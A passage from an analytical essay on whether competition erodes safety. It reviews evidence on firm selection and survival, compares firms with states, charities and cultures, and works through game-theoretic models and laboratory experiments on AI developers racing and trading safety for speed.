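Other researchers find a larger role for selection. Foster, Grim and colleagues compared several ways of measuring productivity and found that the movement of business between producers contributed significantly to growth under all of them, although the size of the contribution varied. Some of the disagreement is about how to split productivity growth into its sources. Bruhn and Grebel (2023), in *The fallacy in productivity decomposition*, used French manufacturing data to show that the common practice of taking logarithms first can distort both the total growth and its apparent sources. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation in productivity growth*, argued that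 the usual split can also go wrong by neglecting changes in the structure of the economy, and used Price's equation to correct it.

American retail is a clear case of replacement. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) reports that single-shop firms' share of retail sales and employment fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Large national chains, whose shops were about 35% more productive, gained almost all of that share. Most small shopkeepers could not have adapted by copying a chain's supply network, even if they saw clearly what was happening. The change took thirty years, even though the chains' advantage was large and lasting.

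Selection has also weakened in the United States. A business has reason to hire when its productivity rises and to shrink or close when it falls. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that employment had become less responsive to these changes in productivity, although the changes themselves had become more varied. The 2018 version of the paper gives figures for manufacturing plants by decade. The table shows the difference in yearly employment growth, in percentage points, between a plant whose productivity is one standard deviation above its industry's average and an average plant.

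| Plants | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech, young firms | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| High-tech, older firms | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Other, young firms | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Other, older firms | just over 5 | just over 5 | about half a point less |

High productivity helps young firms (those under five years old) much more than older ones, and low productivity hurts them much more. After 2000, unproductive plants became more likely to survive.

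The strength of selection among firms has changed over time. The same lead in productivity brought a young high-tech firm little more than half as much extra growth in the 2000s as in the 1990s, and a cost saving from skipped tests would presumably have brought less growth as well. Economists disagree about the cause of the decline. Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024), in *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level*, attribute most of it to the rising cost of changing the size of a workforce, and very little to growing market power.

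### How long companies last

Most large companies eventually disappear. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. In every line of business, half of the companies could be expected to disappear within about ten years, and a company's age made almost no difference to its chances of survival.

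A half-life of ten years means that about 7% of companies disappear each year. Of 1,024 companies listed today, 512 would remain after ten years, 256 after twenty and one after a century. About one company in a thousand would last that long even if all were equally good, which fits Alchian's warning against treating survival as evidence of skill.

The constant death rate is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of selection. If markets steadily removed unfit companies, those that had lasted thirty years should be fitter on average than those that had lasted three, and should die less often. Perhaps older companies gain experience and lose flexibility at about the same pace. Or the qualities that help a company in one decade may be of little use in the next, so past selection would not leave the survivors better suited to new conditions.

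"Death" here includes mergers and acquisitions as well as bankruptcies, as *This is how long your business will last according to science* (Iyengar, 2015) explains. A start-up that sells itself for a billion dollars therefore counts the same as one that goes bankrupt. The figures also track a company only from when it joins the stock market, and by then it has usually survived the risky first years.

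### Companies compared with states, charities and cultures

Four features affect how strongly selection can shape any population. Members must die or shrink often enough to change the population's makeup. The population must be large enough that chance does not determine the result. New or surviving members must copy the successful ones fairly faithfully, or successful traits will disappear with the members that have them. Turnover must also be fast compared with changes in the environment.

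Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, applied the idea to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states compete without a government above them, much as firms compete in a market. States that look after themselves poorly suffer, and the rest copy what works. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, for instance, the other major powers of continental Europe adopted the Prussian military staff system.

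Waltz knew that states disappear far less often than firms. He asked which were more likely to exist in a hundred years, the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He bet on the states. So far each list has lost one member. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Massey Ferguson is now another manufacturer's brand. But Waltz had picked some of the world's largest companies, and the average firm would have done much worse.

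The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* that nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer do. Over roughly 190 years, that is a death rate below 0.4% a year, about a twentieth of the rate for listed companies. The average is misleading, however, because state deaths have been rare since 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest, and warns that violent deaths could become common again if the norm erodes.

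Fazal's work also casts doubt on whether state deaths select for anything. In *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004), she argues that the most vulnerable states are buffers, which lie between two rivals. Poland in 1939 is an example. A government can do little about its country's location, so the deaths of buffer states would not make good or ruthless government more common among the survivors.

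*When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines a state's death as the formal loss of control over its foreign policy. By that definition, a state can die while its towns, courts and customs continue, much as a company's factories may keep operating after a takeover.

A more recent book by the political scientist Douglas Lemke also counts groups that control territory without being recognised as states. According to a note on the book by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), respect for sovereignty since 1945 appears to have lowered the death rate of these groups even more than that of recognised states. Lemke's findings fit the view that states form a society with shared rules better than they fit realism, Waltz's school of thought. Nuclear weapons and American power are other possible explanations for the change. But if the rules were even partly responsible, countries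 that had conquered one another for centuries limited their deadliest form of competition without a world government to enforce the limit.

A firm that fails its customers loses its income, but a charity that serves people badly may keep its funding. The people it serves usually pay little or nothing, and its donors may not know how well it serves them. An endowment can keep a charity open for decades after it stops being useful. Charities also have no shareholders, so a rival can't take one over by buying its shares.

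Official lists are a poor guide to how often charities close, because many stop work without telling anyone. In 2011 the US tax authority removed about 275,000 organisations from its list of tax-exempt bodies because they had filed no returns for three years. It believed most were already defunct. A count of closures based on removal dates would therefore be far too high for 2011 and far too low for the years before.

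Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries that whole cultures face too little selection. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, he argues that the world once had many small peasant cultures, and that famine, disease and war often destroyed those whose customs served them badly. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged them into a few large, rich cultures that rarely die. The shared values of these cultures now change quickly, and little removes the harmful changes. One of his main examples of such a change is falling birth rates.

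Hanson contrasts this with business. A firm's culture can also go wrong, and its managers often cannot fix it, but there are many firms, and one with a healthier culture can take its customers. He therefore expects selection to keep firms' cultures functional while the values of whole societies drift.

The contrast holds for numbers and lifespans. It is less convincing about the strength of selection among established firms, because efficiency only weakly predicts their growth. The phrase "working order" could also mislead. A habit is adaptive, in Hanson's sense, if those who have it survive and spread, and for a firm that habit could be listening to engineers or hiding accidents from regulators. Hanson's fear of selection that is too weak and Hendrycks's fear of what strong selection produces could both be right, because they concern different populations and different traits.

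| | Death rate | Number of competitors | Faithfulness of copying | Time for half to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | About 7% a year for listed companies, higher for new firms | From a handful to many thousands in one industry | Exact for software and manuals, poor for habits and judgement | About 10 years if listed, about 5 if new |
| States | Below 0.4% a year since 1816, close to zero since 1945 | About 200 | Good for weapons and written laws, poor for the way institutions work in practice | About 190 years |
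| Charities | Uncertain, because many closures go unrecorded | More than a million in the United States | Founding documents preserve the purpose but not the quality of the work | Uncertain, and potentially very long with an endowment |
| Cultures | Very low for large modern cultures | Once very many, now few | Once mainly from parents and neighbours, now also from schools and media | Usually centuries |

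Of the four, firms appear the most exposed to selection, mainly because they are short-lived and numerous. This is much more true of restaurants or machine shops than of an industry with four or five leading companies. If one of four firms closes for reasons unrelated to its caution, there is a one-in-four chance that it was the most cautious, and its failure would then look like evidence that caution does not benefit a firm. In such a small group, each company's few decisions about how to adapt are likely to matter more than which company happens to fail.

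### What survival records leave out

Records of productivity and closure rarely include accidents, near misses or neglected precautions, so researchers usually cannot use them to tell whether a careful firm grew more slowly than a careless one, let alone whether its caution was the cause. Even a strong link between efficiency and survival would not show that careful firms are at a disadvantage, since some safe practices also save money. For example, a plant that maintains its machines may have fewer explosions and lose fewer days of production.

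A survival record would reveal little about the three industrial disasters that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite. Ford and Boeing are still in business. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001, more than sixteen years after the gas leak at Bhopal. A researcher who followed the three companies through stock market records would find two survivors and one acquisition, and no sign that any of them had been responsible for deaths.

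Takeovers also make these records harder to interpret. The buyer may keep the target's staff and methods, spread them through a larger organisation or shut them down, and a database of company deaths would count all three as deaths. It would also count xAI as having died when it became part of SpaceX, though xAI went on training models.

Governments also keep some firms alive. In 2008 the United States rescued AIG, an insurer that faced ruinous losses on its guarantees of other companies' debts, because its collapse might have brought down many banks. AIG therefore counts as a success in a survival record. If managers expect such a rescue, size may protect a company better than prudence does. Neglecting safety to grow faster then becomes less dangerous for the company, while the danger to everyone else remains.

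To measure directly whether competition favours or disadvantages cautious firms, researchers would need each firm's safety record and growth, in an industry with many firms and over enough years for some to fail. They would also need to separate the effect of caution from that of good management, which may make a firm both safer and more profitable.

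## Mathematical models of a race between AI developers

Little data tracks companies' safety and growth together, so some economists and political scientists have used theoretical models to study how competition affects safety. They specify each developer's goals and options, then work out what it would choose if it expected its rivals to reason just as carefully. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. These models can show what would have to be true for competition to make developers reckless, but not how companies actually behave.

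### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

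A team receives 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Among companies, e would be high if the winner took the whole market and low if the runner-up could still do good business. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 3, teams can differ in capability by up to three times as much as a team could gain by abandoning all its precautions.

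Suppose that Larch, the invented company that skipped its tests, has one rival, Alder. Let µ and e both be 1, and suppose that neither company knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and his co-authors think AI developers are close to this position in reality, since they know their resources but not how hard the problem is.

If both companies are completely safe, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If Alder cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Larch has the same reason to cut, and each company can raise its expected payoff by cutting further until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where each expects 0.25. A company that alone cut to 0.4 would expect 0.238, and one that alone rose to 0.6 would expect 0.243, so neither has a reason to change. The cuts have halved both companies' expected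 payoffs and created a 50% chance of disaster.

The general solution comes from weighing the gain from a small cut in safety against its cost. A cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut costs the team ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n if there are n teams. The two sides balance when

s = µ/(en)

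or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams instead of two, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own recklessness only when it wins. In a larger field it wins less often, so cutting corners costs it less, while the gain in speed is the same as before.

### What the teams know

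In the next case, each company knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a company with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), which for Larch and Alder is half of x. Less capable companies therefore take more risk. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it doesn't, the leader wins and the runner-up gets s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can keep without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. Two equally capable companies would take no precautions. The average lead between Larch and Alder is one-third,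 so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster in other cases.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
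| Two teams, µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Five teams, µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The danger is lowest in every case when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability, because they have no reason to think that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams reduce the danger slightly, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

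Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a more favourable view of openness. They studied two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with the same trade of safety for speed, but they allowed for luck. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is here the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning. When m is 50, the same lead gives 99%.

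Learning about a rival can lead states to compete less if they find they are far apart, or to cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge up to about m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and more dangerous above that. Armstrong and his co-authors had assumed that the highest score always wins, which is the limit as m grows without bound. Two well-matched rivals then have the strongest possible reason to cut safety, since the smallest advantage decides the race. Even then, public knowledge can be safer if enmity is low, as in the third row of the table.

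The missile race of the 1950s shows how a false belief about a rival can make a country rush. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four.

AI companies can seldom be sure that a slightly better model will win the market, which suggests a low m. The value of m would be higher if the first company to automate its own research could gain a permanent lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each receives less of the benefit of its own precautions. This case fits AI better than the original one, since companies that come second still release their models.

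### How many companies, and with what resources?

In these models, adding safety directly reduces speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a limited stock of resources, such as chips and staff, to divide between safety and speed. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

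When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives. A single developer hurries only to enjoy the benefits sooner, while a firm with rivals also hurries to win the prize before they do. This second motive accounts for more of the firm's effort as the number of rivals grows.

The model has a critical market size. Each firm's expected payoff from AGI is positive when there are fewer firms than this and negative when there are more, but the firms race even when it is negative. For example, suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. With two firms and a 20% chance of catastrophe, each firm has a 40% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 40 − 20 = +20. With five firms and a 30% chance of catastrophe, each has a 14% chance of winning, so its expected payoff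 is 14 − 30 = −16. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm drops out and the rest carry on with the same chance of catastrophe, that firm's expected payoff falls from −16 to −30, because it still faces the catastrophe but can no longer win the prize. Dziuda makes the same point in an article by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

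Giving every firm more resources brings AGI sooner, whatever the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical size, and UChicago Harris describes extra resources as potentially helpful when there are few firms.

A calculation with the figures above shows why this could happen. Suppose that firms discount the future at 5% a year and that AGI is ten years away. If AGI is worth +20 to a firm, cutting the wait by a tenth is worth about 0.62 to it. Once better resources have brought AGI to within a year, cutting the wait by a tenth is worth only about 0.10. The firm then has less reason to hurry, so it can give a larger share of its resources to safety. If AGI is worth −16, the firm loses about 0.50 when a ten-year wait is cut by a tenth, but only 0.08 when a one-year wait is. It therefore has less reason to delay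 AGI, but it still wants to beat its rivals, so it moves resources towards speed.

A limit on AI chips could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one. A government would find it hard to tell which kind of market it faced, because the critical size depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the firms would lose in one.

More rivals may not always make things worse. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, an earlier paper by one of the same economists, concluded that two competitors can be the most dangerous number. In that model, looser restrictions make a player's product stronger, and the least restricted product alone determines whether there is a catastrophe. All players end up equally reckless, and the player who values winning most sets the level. The gain from loosening restrictions is proportional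 to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small improvement is less likely to decide a contest with many entrants. If the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, the danger to each player falls more slowly than this gain as N rises, so a larger group is more careful.

These two papers reach different conclusions partly because they treat resources and danger differently. One splits a fixed stock of chips among more companies, while the other adds companies that bring their own. In Polborn's model, each added company is also only as dangerous as the least careful one already there. If each new company brought a separate chance of catastrophe, a larger group would look worse.

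### Can rivals slow down together?

The models so far treat the race as a single decision, but real companies can watch one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

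Suppose that developing at full speed adds 40 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth, and that a rival developing at full speed subtracts 20. Safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 40 − 20, or 20% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, it grows by half as much, so racing adds 10 points. If only one firm slows down, its own growth falls by half of 40, or 20 points. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever development is ahead of safety, these two figures, 10 and 20 points, are the boundaries between the possible outcomes.

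| Yearly rate of disaster if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Both race |
| Between 10% and 20% | Both race or both keep pace with safety |
| Above 20% | Both keep pace, if they start level and no further ahead than safety research |

Fudenberg and Koh found that perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high. A leading firm facing a 25% rate of disaster would slow down even if its rival did not, because its own pause would remove the danger for a time. At intermediate risk, each firm would slow down only if it believed the other would too. This result is more hopeful than most, but the thresholds are alarming. In the example, two firms race without hesitation at a 9% yearly rate of disaster because they count only their own lost profits.

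David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which developers deploy a dangerous system even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that greater danger widens the gap between what they do and what would be best for everyone. The difference depends on whether one developer's restraint makes anybody safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader alone determines the danger, so it can remove the danger by stopping. If a rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, the developer faces the same catastrophe whether or not it deploys, so its choice depends only on the prize.

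Repeated interaction can also help prevent a race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. When the expected costs of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first, both countries may still accelerate, but an agreement to hold back is more stable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain such an agreement if each threatens to race permanently once the other breaks it.

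Such a threat works only if a firm notices in time that its rival has sped up. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and a longer gap between internal use and release lets a firm that speeds up build a larger lead before its rivals respond. When the risk is in the middle range, firms keep to the slow pace only if this gap is short enough. Openness can therefore help sustain the slow pace here, which it could not do in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the teams choose only once and cannot respond to what a rival did. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the gap.

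### Which incentive causes the haste?

A developer may hurry because it wants to beat its rivals or because other people would bear most of the harm. Gan (2026) tried to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three laboratories racing through this period take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power that each could use to make its AI more capable, at the level that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

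Removing the contest for the prize, while each laboratory still bears only its share of the danger, closes more than 90% of the gap between those two probabilities. Removing the contest closes less of the gap if the shared danger is dealt with first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by another group, assumed that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research, and set the strength of the contest at the level that would produce that choice. The contest was bound to look strong because the other motives could not account for so much speed. The calculation is more useful for comparing policies. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its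 computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because the laboratories keep racing at the same speed.

One laboratory acting alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. UChicago Harris is more optimistic, saying that if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down as well. Rivals slow down in both models, though by different amounts, and neither result helps a company whose rivals do not believe its promise.

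### When safety pays

In a 2019 paper without a formal model, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that a developer may have good commercial reasons to be careful. A company that causes harm can have to pay damages and lose its reputation and customers who want a reliable system. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves these incentives out of its model, but they are easy to add.

Let p be the penalty that a company expects if its own system causes a disaster, as a fraction of the prize. It includes fines, damages and lost business, and allows for the chance that the company escapes them. Winning is now worth s − (1 − s)p. If no team knows any capability, the equilibrium level of safety becomes

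s = (p + µ(1 + p)/n)/(e + p)

up to a maximum of 1. For Larch and Alder this is 0.5 + p/(1 + p). The same change to the other two versions gives the remaining columns.

| Expected penalty | Nobody knows any capability | Each company knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| A third of the prize | 25% | 42% | 42% |
| Equal to the prize | 0% | 17% | 21% |
| Three times the prize | 0% | 2% | 6% |

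A penalty equal to the prize makes both companies completely safe if they do not know their capabilities. Since there are then no disasters, neither company pays the penalty, and each company's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so both would vote for such a law. Bueno de Mesquita draws a similar lesson from his own model in the UChicago Harris article, saying that companies may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest.

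The penalty reduces risk less when capabilities are public. Two evenly matched companies keep cutting safety until winning has no expected value for either of them. This happens at s = p/(1 + p), where s is the probability that the winner's AI is safe and p is the penalty as a multiple of the prize. If the penalty equals the prize, they still run a 50% risk.

A penalty of that size may also be impossible to collect. Suppose the prize is worth $300 billion, Larch could pay at most $30 billion, and a court would hold it responsible half the time. The expected penalty is $15 billion, or 5% of the prize, and lowers the chance of disaster only from 50% to 45%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, all of which make a court less likely to find anyone responsible. *When Does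 Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making developers buy insurance against catastrophes. Insurers would require minimum precautions before providing cover, so the incentive would not depend on collecting money after a catastrophe. The model shows how large penalties would need to be, but judging how well real penalties work requires studies of regulation.

If buyers prefer reliable systems, a company may also regain some of the ground it loses by being careful. Regaining half of it has the same effect as doubling µ. Without any penalty, the chances of disaster in the first row then fall from 50%, 67% and 67% to 0%, 33% and 42%. If companies regained all the lost ground, they would have no reason to cut safety. But buyers mostly notice everyday mistakes, so a company could win them over with a model that rarely gets a sum wrong, and leave a rare and catastrophic fault in place.

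Companies could also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* shows that in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, an early agreement to do so can in theory bring complete safety and make every firm better off. If Larch and Alder agreed that the winner would give the loser a third of its winnings, losing to a successful rival would be worth half as much as winning. This would lower e from 1 to 0.5 and remove the danger, as long as neither company knows its own capability or its rival's. The leader has less reason to sign once the companies know who is ahead.

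### What the results depend on

If e is 1, a disaster is no worse for a company than losing the race. That may be a reasonable assumption about a failure that mostly harms strangers, but it is a strange one about a failure that could kill the company's own staff. If a company considers losing to be halfway between winning and a disaster, e is 0.5. The third row of the first table then applies, and the danger disappears only if the companies know nothing about their capabilities.

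All these calculations for Larch and Alder also assume that both companies know how dangerous their systems are. If they instead believed the chance of disaster was two-thirds of its true value at every level of safety, they would drop every precaution in the version where neither company knows its own capability or its rival's. The true chance of disaster would then rise from 50% to 100%. Competition magnifies the effect of the mistake because each company cuts safety in response to the other as well as to its own false belief. Better evidence about the danger could therefore reduce the risk as much as a large penalty would.

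These models also represent each developer as a single, calculating decision-maker, whereas a real company has founders, investors and staff who want different things. Some researchers don't assume that developers calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead uses an evolutionary model of four simple strategies, which reproduces the behaviour of the paper's experimental subjects.

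The modellers chose their values for enmity, decisiveness and the importance of capability largely as illustrations, and small changes in these values can greatly alter the risk. For Larch and Alder, with no penalty and no knowledge of their capabilities, any value of e up to 0.5 gives no danger. At e = 0.6 the chance of disaster is 17%, and at e = 0.8 it is 38%. An executive who privately rated losing the race as slightly more painful could move the company from complete safety to serious risk, and no outsider could observe the difference in advance.

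## Laboratory experiments on competition and risk-taking

In a laboratory experiment, researchers pay people according to their choices and observe what they do. They therefore don't need the assumption, made in most models of a race, that everyone calculates the best move. Most of the relevant experiments measure cheating, generosity or willingness to cause harm for money, but one from 2026 imitates an AI race.

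### Markets and mice

In 2012 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were left over from animal experiments and would have died anyway, and the researchers bought and looked after the ones that participants saved. Some participants chose alone between taking €10 and saving a mouse, and 45.9% took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. Of those assigned to be sellers, 72.2% were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded in 2013 that markets erode moral values.

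Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, pointed out that about the same share of mice died either way, 45.9% when people chose alone and 47.7% when they bargained. Falk and Szech had argued that far fewer should have died in the bargaining, because if people had kept the same scruples, both members of a pair would have been willing in only 45.9% × 45.9%, or 21.1%, of cases. Breyer and Weimann replied that this calculation is wrong, because someone who would accept €5 can make a deal with someone who insists on €15. They also thought that choosing alone at a fixed price is more like ordinary shopping than haggling with one other person is, which would mean the experiment had its market and non-market conditions the wrong way round.

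Falk and Szech had also let the pairs bargain ten times, while people who chose alone decided only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir varied bargaining and repetition separately. Their participants, students in Zurich, could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs, the average cost of surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The researchers reproduced the original result when they compared a single decision without bargaining to ten rounds of bargaining, but they found that repetition rather than bargaining had caused it.

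The scoring may be part of the reason, because Falk and Szech classed people by the lowest price they were willing to accept in any of the ten rounds. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in in each round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once, with or without a market.

### Forty-five tests of one question

A single experiment can mislead because of one choice in its design. To measure how much such choices matter, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked 45 research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the designs, and within each design to a competitive or a non-competitive version.

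In one experiment, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for £0.10 a puzzle. In the competitive version, they could also win £0.70 by reporting a higher score than a stranger did. The team measured how much people exaggerated. In another experiment, people competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity. A third team awarded only symbolic medals.

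On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with a Cohen's d of about −0.09. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With an effect this size, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than one from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

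Results varied across designs by much more than chance would explain. Eight teams found evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two found evidence that it made behaviour better, and 35 found no clear effect. The standard deviation of the true effect across designs was about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, however many people took part.

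Bad behaviour helped people win in 26 of the 45 designs, much as skipping safety tests would help a company in an AI race. It did not help in the other 19. Whether bad behaviour helped, what kind of behaviour was measured and whether there were money prizes together explained only 3% to 6% of the variation between designs, but 45 is too few to rule out a real difference.

One team reported in The Conversation (2023) that people who lost a number-guessing contest became more dishonest (d = −0.34), while winners did not change. The team had not planned to compare winners and losers, and nobody had repeated the comparison, but it suggests that losing may increase dishonesty more than competing does.

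### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment on a similar question in July 2026. They paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The task instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. Each point was worth two pence.

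The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players could not plan for the last round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. Only the winner could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the actual chance was this maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe.

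The table gives a player's expected points from a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |
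| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player with a cautious rival could win by playing Unsafe just once, and this was worth doing at every level of risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player with a reckless rival did best by staying half a step behind and deliberately losing.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, recording them before they collected data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices in the race. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, people played Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and those who chose riskier gambles did not play Unsafe more often.

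The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its members played Unsafe 64% of the time. The groups also differed in makeup, with 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk no longer had a clear effect.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The analysis covered 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 45% chance to 66%.

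The paper has weaker evidence for the finding in its title, that falling behind makes people reckless. Players who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Even then, the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

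The rules also gave losing players a reason other than fear to take risks. A setback could hurt only a winner. Unlike a company that comes second in a real race, a player with no hope of catching up could therefore collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk.

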